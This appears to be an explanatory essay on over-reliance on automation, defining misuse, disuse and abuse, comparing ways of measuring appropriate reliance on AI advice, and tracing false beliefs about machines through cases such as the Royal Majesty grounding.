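# Misuse of automation: how false beliefs about machines lead people to rely on them wrongly

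## What misuse of automation means

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, misuse of automation means relying on a machine when it would have been better to check it or do without it. This is also called over-reliance. The term "misuse" does not imply bad intent. A ship's officer who steers in good faith by a faulty position display is misusing it.

Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper supplied much of the field's vocabulary, used "automation" to mean a machine, usually a computer, carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. The term is broad enough to cover a dishwasher, an autopilot, and a language model that summarises a contract for a lawyer.

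The early cases came from cockpits, ships' bridges and process plants. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, begins with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and by Lee and See's account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their remaining case, people relied on automation too little. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

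These were workplaces with professionals in charge of the equipment, which matters when the same terms are applied to cars and chatbots. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a written debate among three engineers, Abbink argues that handing control back and forth between human and machine works in airliners because of conditions that driving lacks. Airlines select pilots, train them at length and put them in pairs. Pilots also have checklists and air traffic control to help them, and they usually have far more time to react than drivers do.

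### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation under four words.

*Use* means that the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. For example, a driver sets the cruise control on an empty motorway and cancels it on reaching roadworks.

*Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring the machine properly. For example, a driver might follow the satnav down a lane, past a sign warning of a closed bridge.

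*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when a cook takes the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. False alarms are the usual cause, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a kitchen has one fire in 10,000 days, and the alarm catches every fire but goes off wrongly on one day in a hundred. The cook will hear about a hundred false alarms for each real one and take the battery out, even though the detector is good by most standards.

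*Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who must work with the machine. Those people are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. For example, a supermarket might replace its cashiers with ten self-service tills and keep one employee to clear the errors on all ten.

Of the four words, "use" is neutral, while "misuse" and "disuse" name opposite errors by the operator. "Abuse" names an error by someone else, often made years earlier and elsewhere, and it can lead the operator to make both errors at once. The lone supermarket employee, with several tills flashing, soon clears the warnings without reading them, which is disuse of the warnings. The same employee misuses the tills by assuming that any till without a flashing light has charged the customer correctly. The 1997 scheme therefore already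 allowed for causes of misuse outside the operator's own thinking.

People often use several narrower terms in place of misuse. De Winter and colleagues list overtrust (more trust than the machine's reliability warrants), complacency (too little checking) and automation bias (relying on the machine's output to save mental effort). Each term describes part of the process, while misuse describes the outcome, in which a person relied on the machine but should not have. Judging whether they should have requires a standard, and Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) used what a rational decision maker would have done given the gains and losses at stake, in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory.

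*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill at working with AI, still starts from the same four categories. It uses the pairing of misuse with disuse to argue that a test that rewards people for catching the AI's errors must also check that they leave correct output alone, since otherwise someone who rejects everything would get full marks.

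### Over-reliance or a broken assumption

Lee and See kept the words misuse and disuse but gave misuse a narrower meaning. By their definition, people misuse a machine if they "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and so depend on it where they should not.

Every automated system works only under certain conditions. A navigation system needs a satellite signal, a lane-keeping system needs painted lane edges, and a program that processes a column of figures needs them in the right currency. Under the 2004 wording, a person misuses a system by continuing to rely on it without realising that one of these conditions no longer holds. The person relies on it because of a false belief about the machine or its circumstances.

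Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 definition counts any overreliance on automation as misuse, whatever the reason. A tired translator might know that a translation program sometimes drops a "not" and still send off its text unread. This is misuse by the 1997 definition, but it fits Lee and See's definition badly because the translator took the risk knowingly rather than inadvertently. A second translator might know about the dropped negatives but forget to check for them that evening. That lapse is inadvertent, though it would be a stretch to call it a false belief.

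The definition of misuse affects any inquiry into its causes. If misuse means unknowingly violating an assumption, then mistaken or missing knowledge explains nearly all of it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The broader definition is a better starting point because it leaves the question open. It would be unfair to hold Lee and See too tightly to the narrower definition, which comes from a single sentence in their introduction, since their model includes many factors besides beliefs.

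### Belief, trust and reliance

That model depends on distinguishing three things that people conflate in ordinary speech. Lee and See surveyed the literature and found that researchers used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and even the state of having done so. To separate these meanings, they borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

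With a machine, the sequence might start with a night-shift operator at a chemical plant who has watched an automatic controller hold a tank's temperature steady for two years and *believes* that it always does. This belief leads to *trust*, the attitude that the controller will help get the job done when the outcome is uncertain and something could go wrong. The operator then intends to leave the controller on tonight. Leaving it on and turning to other work is the behaviour called *reliance*.

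Trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators can also rely on a system they trust little. An operator who has begun to doubt a temperature controller may leave it running because three alarms are sounding elsewhere in the plant and nobody is free to take over. Reliance therefore also depends on workload, the operator's confidence in working by hand, and their understanding of the situation. A researcher who defines trust as the act of relying will count the effects of all these factors as effects of trust.

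Much the same is true of AI models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes trust as guiding people's intention to rely on a system, while their actual reliance also depends on whether they want to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or find out what the system can do. A student who is short of time may paste in a chatbot's answer without having any particular view of its accuracy.

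After an accident, investigators can often establish what a crew did or failed to do, but they have to infer what the crew believed. Trust in the autopilot sometimes explains why pilots did not take over, but investigators need evidence of that trust beyond the failure to take over, such as what the pilots said at the time or how they had used the system before. Without such evidence, they cannot assess calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matched what the machine could do.

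### The other meaning of "misuse"

People in AI policy usually use "misuse" in a different sense, to mean deliberate harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reserves the word for cases in which a user intentionally instructs an AI system to do something harmful against the developer's wishes. It puts harm that an AI system causes by error in a separate category, "mistakes". Under these definitions, a fraudster who has a model write scam letters is misusing it, but a patient who follows its wrong advice about a dose is not.

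These classifications of AI risk still include over-reliance, but separately from misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put scams, fraud and blackmail under malicious use and discuss automation bias in a later chapter on human autonomy. The taxonomy used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has separate categories for "Malicious actors & misuse" and "Overreliance & unsafe use". A human factors researcher would look for misuse under the second.

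Even within AI research, "misuse" has more than one meaning. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies the word both to a user who relies on a model's incorrect medical advice and to an attacker who tricks a model into writing malicious code.

The EU's AI Act adds a further sense by distinguishing a system's misuse from its intended purpose. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, borrows these terms to classify what went wrong. Its coders record misuse when someone used a system in a way that did not fit its purpose. When people used a system for what it was evidently for and it did harm through its own errors, they record the use as within purpose. The Royal Majesty's crew used a navigation system to navigate, so this rule would not count their case as misuse, although in human factors it is a textbook example. Incident counts and risk rankings that use the word are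 therefore a poor guide to over-reliance unless the reader knows which sense their compilers meant.

### Wrong beliefs, or something else?

In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a mountain valley towards Cali, in Colombia. As Dzindolet and colleagues retell it, the crew typed part of the code for a radio beacon near Cali into the flight computer. The database held two very similar codes. The computer listed the matches, with a beacon at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind the aircraft, at the top. The crew picked the first entry out of long habit. The aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and soon flew into a mountainside.

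One can describe this as a false belief, because the crew assumed the top entry in the list was the beacon ahead of them. It was equally a way to save effort, because they did not check the entry against their position, and a case of bad design, because somebody had built a list that could put a beacon behind the aircraft first. All three descriptions are accurate, and they point to different remedies.

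Researchers have disagreed about the causes of misuse from early on. Parasuraman and Riley list workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously it displays its state as the factors that affect monitoring. None of these is a belief, though a long run of reliable service may well affect monitoring by creating one. Dzindolet and colleagues adopted three explanations from earlier work on cockpit automation: people accept the machine's answer instead of searching for their own because thinking is tiring, they regard the machine as the better authority, and they make less effort because they feel that they share the responsibility with it. Only the deference to authority depends directly on what someone believes about the machine. By contrast, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) gives more weight to errors of judgement,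 such as not recognising that there is a choice between the automatic and the manual way, or misjudging how useful each would be. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the causes among the user, the technical design and the organisation.

Some early experiments suggest that people's reliance on a machine can depend only loosely on what they know about its accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, half of which contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid also judged whether a soldier was present, and the students knew that it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group. When they saw the aid's answer before giving their own, they tended to accept its errors at every level of accuracy. In related studies, students saw the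 aid's answer only after giving their own, and then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own record or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own record.

The comparison is rough, because answering a slide and placing a bet are different acts. It also does not rule out belief as a cause. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of the betting studies said they trusted the aid less than themselves, so some had evidently heard the figures but not been persuaded. Still, accurate information about the machine did not prevent misuse in the slide task or disuse in the betting studies.

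How much of the recorded misuse of automation comes from wrong beliefs about machines, and how much from waning attention, the wish to save effort, and designs that make failures hard to notice? If wrong beliefs are the main cause, honest labelling and better training should remove most of the problem. If the other causes matter more, even a perfectly informed operator will go on misusing the machine.

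## When relying on a machine is a mistake, and how it is measured

Judging reliance by what a rational decision maker would do requires weighing gains against losses. Often the choice is only whether to accept the machine's output or to check it first, and the standard then depends on four numbers.

### The cost of a check

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *L* the loss when an error gets through, *c* the cost of one check, and *d* the share of errors that a check catches. Someone who never checks loses *e × L* per case on average. Someone who always checks pays *c* every time and still loses *e × (1 − d) × L* to the errors that slip past. Checking is the better choice when

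*e × d × L > c*

Suppose a bookkeeper uses a program to read invoices into a firm's accounts. A misread invoice costs £100 to put right. Checking an entry against the original costs £2 in time and catches nine errors in ten. Checking therefore saves money when the error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.9 × 100), or about 2.2 per cent.

The program misreads 5 per cent of invoices, but the bookkeeper believes it misreads 1 per cent and so skips the check. This is misuse caused by a false belief about the machine. The firm loses an average of £5 per invoice, when checking would have reduced the loss to £2.50 (£2 for the check and 50p for missed errors).

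The same false belief can be harmless. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the bookkeeper's estimate would be off by half, but skipping the check would still be the right decision. A mistaken belief about the error rate leads to a mistaken decision only if the believed rate and the true rate are on opposite sides of the threshold.

Misuse does not require a false belief either. Suppose the bookkeeper knows that the rate is 5 per cent, but the firm bears the loss from a misread invoice, while she bears the tedium of checking and risks only a telling-off, which she would pay £10 to avoid. Her own threshold is then 2 ÷ (0.9 × 10), or about 22 per cent. Because 5 per cent is below that, she skips the check, which is still misuse from the firm's point of view even though her beliefs are accurate.

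The rule is a simplification, partly because it assumes that checking never does harm. If the bookkeeper also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct entries, at a cost of £100 each, the threshold roughly doubles, to 4.3 per cent. The rule also requires an error rate, but nobody can look up the right answer for much of the advice people now take from language models. For such advice, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) lists similar considerations for deciding when to rely on it directly and when to check: the stakes, whether the decision can be undone, the cost of verification, and whether outside experts are available.

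### Judging by the outcome

At a true error rate of 1 per cent, the bookkeeper is right to skip the check, because she loses £1 per invoice on average instead of £2.10. Over a hundred invoices, she still has about a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one error through. Anyone who investigates the error will find that she did not check, and she will seem careless. At a true rate of 5 per cent, skipping the check is a mistake, but she will seem efficient because 95 of every 100 unchecked entries are correct on average. The outcome alone therefore cannot show whether she misused the machine.

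*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) names the two ways of judging reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that proved correct or rejected advice that proved wrong. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person deferred to the machine where it could be expected to outperform them. The paper objects to outcome grading because luck can change the verdict on the same policy. Strategy grading is close to the cost rule, although it leaves out the time and effort of checking.

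It may not even be obvious which outcome should count. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. By the usual scoring, the reliance was appropriate because the hiker followed correct advice. Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the decision a success.

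The machine can also be entirely responsible for a person's good results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats the success rate of someone who just submits the AI's answer as a floor under everyone's score. If the floor is *f* and a person's chance of success on a test item is *P*, the item gives only *1 − f/P* of the information about that person that it would give without a floor. For example, if copying succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a skilled user succeeds 90 per cent, the item gives about a ninth of the information.

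### Comparing errors

Most measures of reliance are still based on outcomes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, proposes two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. The bookkeeper who skips the check at a 1 per cent error rate scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, even though she has made the best choice open to her.

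Dzindolet and colleagues used a related comparison in their experiments with the camouflaged soldier. They defined misuse as the probability that a participant erred when the aid was wrong, *p(error | aid wrong)*, and disuse as the same probability when it was right, *p(error | aid right)*. Because the first probability was higher, they concluded that participants were more prone to misuse than to disuse.

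That inference conflicts with the cost rule. If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and a participant is right 60 per cent of the time unaided and cannot tell when the aid is wrong, the participant's best policy is always to follow the aid. The probability of error is then 1 when the aid is wrong and 0 when it is right, which is the most extreme misuse the comparison can register. If the participant instead ignores the aid, and the two make their mistakes independently, the participant errs 40 per cent of the time whether the aid is right or wrong. The comparison then shows no leaning towards misuse, even though the participant makes four times as many errors as when following the aid.

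Slide difficulty can produce the same pattern. A contrast detector probably fails most often on the slides with the best camouflage, and people fail on those too. Participants who never saw the aid's answer might therefore make more mistakes on the slides where the aid was wrong.

One remedy is to calculate how well a person could have done with the aid and compare their actual performance with that. Bartlett and McCarley did this in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, for users of an aid that was 93 per cent reliable. They compared users' results with the predictions of seven statistical models of how two imperfect judges might combine their judgements. Comparison with the ideal model measures how much useful information the user wasted, regardless of the direction of the errors.

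### Measuring changes of mind

Many experiments now ask people for an answer, show them the machine's advice, and let them revise. For numerical estimates the usual measure is *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|*

A caterer who expects 200 guests, sees a forecast of 300 and settles on 250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

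The number measures how far someone moved, but whether that was too far depends on how good the two estimates were. If the caterer's guesses are typically off by 20 guests and the forecasts by 10, and their errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight on the forecast is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8. If the two were equally accurate, the best weight would be 0.5, and a caterer who gave the forecast 0.8 would be over-relying on it.

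Researchers who want to classify each person as relying or not relying on advice must also choose a cut-off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports results for cut-offs at weights of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.01, a person who barely moved toward the advice counts as relying on it, while at 0.99 only a person who adopted it almost completely does.

For questions with distinct answers, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios:

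*relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right*

*relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong*

Both ratios run from 0 to 1 and leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether a person who ends up with that answer relied on the machine or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases too. Measuring reliance this way improves on counting agreement because it distinguishes between people who gave up a right answer because of the advice and people who would have been wrong anyway.

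The ratios still do not show how much people should rely on advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59 per cent and relative self-reliance was 71.87 per cent. The researchers interpreted the first figure as severe under-reliance, the usual term for disuse in these studies. But they had picked the 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them, and this group was right 55.5 per cent of the time before seeing any advice. Participants who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore it, which would have given them ratios of 0 and 100 per cent.

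In its ordinary test the same AI was 86 per cent accurate. At that rate those participants should have followed it every time, which would have given them ratios of 100 per cent and 0. But they had no accuracy figure and only two practice reviews to judge it by. Schemmer and colleagues note that when a machine's errors are random, and so impossible to spot, people should always follow it if it does better than they do on average. This makes a perfect score on both ratios unreachable in practice.

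The two ratios together are more useful for finding out what an intervention did. If both rise, people have become better at telling good advice from bad. If relative AI reliance rises while relative self-reliance falls, they may only be following the machine more. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than without any explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the gain and 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the loss, but they point in opposite directions.

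A single score would hide this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that accuracy can rise simply because people follow more advice. Suppose a program is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Someone who follows it on a random 70 per cent of them and reverses it on the rest gets 62 per cent right (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Following it on a random 90 per cent raises this to 74 per cent, even though the person is no better at judging when the program is right.

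The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) may be an example of this. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

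Schoeffer and colleagues have a more basic reservation about asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Many real decisions include no such step, and people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, so the procedure could make people look less reliant on the machine than they are at work.

### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

Studies of people working with AI often find that the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet the same studies often find that most errors come from accepting wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute this contradiction to judging the person's reliance in each case by whether the AI happened to be right.

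They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. The right level is that of an ideal user who has the same information and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. Someone above that level over-relies, and someone below it under-relies. To find out what the errors cost, they compare four average payoffs:

- *R*, the ideal user's payoff
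- *R₀*, the payoff from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better
- *Rₘ*, the best payoff possible for someone who accepts the AI's answer as often as the real participant but on the right occasions
- *B*, the real participant's payoff

*reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)*

*discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)*

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong places.

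An invented example shows how much this can differ from the ratios. For each of 100 insurance claims, a clerk judges whether the claim is genuine, sees a program's verdict, and then makes a final decision.

| Clerk's first answer | Program's verdict | Claims | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |
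| | **Total** | **100** | **85** |

The clerk's relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. Relative self-reliance is 1 out of 6, or 17 per cent. The clerk accepted most of the good advice and nearly all of the bad, which looks like plain over-reliance.

Suppose nothing in the claims shows when the program is wrong. The program was right in 30 of the 36 disagreements, so an ideal user would follow it in all 36 and get 90 claims right. The clerk followed it in 29 and got 85 right. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the clerk relied on the program too little.

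Suppose instead that the six claims on which the program misled the clerk, or could have, were the only handwritten ones. An ideal user would then follow the program in the other 30 disagreements and get 96 claims right. Someone who followed it 29 times, as the clerk did, but only when it was right, would get 95. The clerk lost one claim by relying on the program slightly too little and ten by relying on it for the wrong claims. Divided by *R − R₀*, which is 6 here, the losses are 0.17 and 1.67. Telling the clerk to trust the program less would not help in either version, but telling the clerk about handwriting would help a great deal in the second.

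Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People in the experiment answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on.

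The measured size of that loss depends on how much the ideal user is assumed to know. When every case is different, as with passages of text, fitting the ideal user to the recorded answers by computer in effect gives that user hindsight. Guo and colleagues used this generous version for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious one. Their payoffs also depend only on whether the chosen answer is right and don't account for the effort of working out whom to believe, so a busy clerk who sensibly declines to study each claim will show a discrimination loss.

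None of these measures includes *c*, the cost of a check, and few studies record checking at all. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbots used to search for information, records whether people gave the chatbot's answer, whether they were right, and what they did to check the answer, such as how many web pages they opened before answering. Judging whether they opened too few would still require knowing how much they lost by answering wrongly.

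### What studies have measured so far

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten assessed the final decision by whether people had followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured how much the AI influenced people, positively or negatively.

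The three approaches label the same event differently. When a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it, the labels are "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". When the person and the AI are both wrong from start to finish, the first approach counts this as over-reliance, the second excludes it, and the third counts it as "detrimental reliance". Two studies could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

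Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. The stakes can be tiny. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed fee. Even with advice that was wrong half the time, participants who caught every error would have earned an average of only 6 cents more per review. Those who accept advice without much thought may be making a reasonable choice, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how a radiologist or pilot would behave.

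Benk and Sokol doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. They object that Guo and colleagues assume known payoffs and a fixed set of options, which people facing open-ended decisions do not have. The objection also applies to the cost rule. It is a minor problem for the bookkeeper, who could estimate all four numbers from a few hundred invoices, but a serious one for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job.

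Benk and Sokol also complain that researchers measure whether trust is calibrated and whether reliance is appropriate in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people agree with the AI and follow it. But one bookkeeper may skip the check because she thinks the error rate is 1 per cent, and another may skip it knowing that the rate is 5 per cent. Researchers who count skipped checks cannot tell which bookkeeper holds a false belief unless they also ask each of them what error rate she expects.

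## How people come to hold false beliefs about a machine

The bookkeeper overestimated how good her program was. She thought it misread 1 per cent of invoices, but it misread 5 per cent. Someone can also know how good a machine is and be wrong about whether it is switched on.

### Three kinds of false belief

Suppose a grower has an automatic climate controller in her greenhouse.

A grower might be wrong about what a machine can do. She believes it controls temperature and humidity, but it controls only temperature, so mould spreads through her tomatoes.

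A person might be wrong about the conditions in which a machine can do its job. For example, a gardener knows that a controller cools her greenhouse by opening the roof vents, but not that the vents lock shut in a high wind. On a hot, windy day she goes out, trusting the controller, and the plants overheat.

She might be wrong about *what the controller is doing now*. She understands how it works, but yesterday her assistant switched it to manual to clean the vents and forgot to switch it back.

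A good manual would correct her beliefs about humidity and wind, but it would not help with the switch, because a belief about a machine's present state can become false when that state changes. She has to keep checking the switch to keep her belief accurate, and whether she checks depends on what else she believes. If she thinks the controller returns to automatic by itself after an hour, she has no reason to check.

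### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information people use to judge automation into performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been so far. *Process* is how it works, and *purpose* is why its designers built it. The grower can learn about performance from her thermometer, process from a wiring diagram and purpose from the brochure.

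Few people have all of this information, so they infer the rest from what they know. Suppose the controller's sensor hangs by the greenhouse door, but the greenhouse has stayed at 24 degrees for two summers. The grower reasons from performance to process and concludes that the controller measures the air around the plants. She will discover her mistake only when somebody props the door open on a cold day. She may also reason from purpose to performance. The makers designed the controller to protect crops, so she expects it to protect them from frost, although it has no heater. Product names, a human-like appearance and a chatbot's fluent answers can all encourage people to expect abilities that a machine lacks.

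People may also extend their trust from one part of a machine to another. Lee and See say that trust has low "functional specificity" when it reflects the system as a whole instead of its separate functions and modes. A grower who has seen the temperature control work well may assume the watering timer in the same box works just as well.

People can form beliefs about a machine before they have any experience of it. Lee and See report an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. One early theory had instead held that trust in automation starts with observed performance and only later develops into a general faith in the machine.

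### Expectations and hearsay

Many people seem to expect machines to be almost perfect. The best-known evidence comes from *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), by Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe, who ran three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to disuse the automated aids. To explain this, the researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema". On this account, people expect a colleague to make mistakes, but a machine's error contradicts their expectations, so they remember it.

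This theory predicts misuse until the user sees the machine fail, and disuse afterwards. The experiments support the second prediction better than the first, because disuse was the behaviour that needed explaining. Not everyone starts with such high expectations. Some participants in the earlier betting studies trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Experience with other machines may also matter, since pilots in a study that Lee and See cite relied on automation more than students did.

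A generally favourable view of machines does not necessarily lead to misuse. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency about automation, then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

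Hearsay can influence people as much as experience does. Lee and See describe research by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the effect. Institutions can also lead people to trust. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A certificate may likewise lead people to trust a machine, even if it covers less than they suppose. The ship Royal Majesty held the highest construction rating from the classification society Det Norske Veritas, but classification did not have to cover navigation equipment.

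### Long runs without failure

A machine that has never failed is easy to overrate. Suppose it has worked *n* times in a row. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, comes from

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 300 uses without a fault, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. That limit holds only if the next use resembles the previous ones. After two mild winters, the grower has no evidence of how her controller performs with ice on the vents.

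The *first-failure effect* is the idea that people cope worst with a machine's first failure after a long run of working well, and do better with later ones. The evidence is mixed. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Performance suffered in both cases, but accuracy fell much further when the aid was wrong. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no aid, so the results do not show whether a second failure would have gone better than the first.

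Experiencing a machine's failures does not always prepare people for later ones. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on a simulated plant. For some the automation was fully reliable, for others it missed faults, and for the rest it misdiagnosed them. A week later everyone faced both kinds of failure. The training had led the groups to trust the automation to different degrees, but these differences disappeared during the test. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because they had learned to expect missed faults but not wrong diagnoses.

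Even a clear first-failure effect would not prove that a false belief caused it. Someone who knows that a machine can fail may still be startled when it does, or be out of practice at doing the job by hand.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The crew of the Royal Majesty had seen their navigation equipment fail many times, but it had usually failed noisily, and this misled them. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), records the officers' testimony alongside data from the ship, so readers can compare what the officers believed with what was true.

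The ship left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995, carrying 1,509 people. The navigator had tested the instruments and found them in perfect order. Shortly after departure, he compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land. The two positions were within about a mile of each other, and he correctly believed that the GPS was working.

The belief became false within about an hour and a quarter of departure, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which means estimating a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. This calculation did not correct for wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship west-southwest. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the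 voyage. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions, just as it had when they came from satellites.

| Time | What the officers believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| From about 13:10 on 9 June | The GPS was fixing the ship's position by satellite | The GPS was estimating it by dead reckoning |
| Each hour | Plotting the position on a chart checked the ship's progress | The plotted positions came from the same faulty receiver |
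| Throughout | An alarm would sound if the GPS position became unreliable | This alarm could not detect a slow drift |
| 18:45 to 19:20 on 10 June | A radar target was the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away from the first |
| From about 20:30 | The ship was in the traffic lanes | It was approaching the shoals off Nantucket Island |

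At 22:25 the ship ran aground, 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The receiver had been without a satellite signal for about 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours of drifting that Lee and See describe.

The officers' belief about the alarm mattered most. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. On earlier voyages, poor reception had sometimes made the GPS position jump about, which usually set off the alarm. The officers could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong when the alarm was silent. But once the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed data, so they drifted away from the ship's true position together and the alarm didn't sound.

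In Lee and See's terms, the officers had inferred process, or how the equipment worked, from its past performance. This left them with a false belief about what the alarm could do, so when it stayed silent, they misjudged what the GPS was doing. The NTSB thought they probably did not know of the alarm's limitation.

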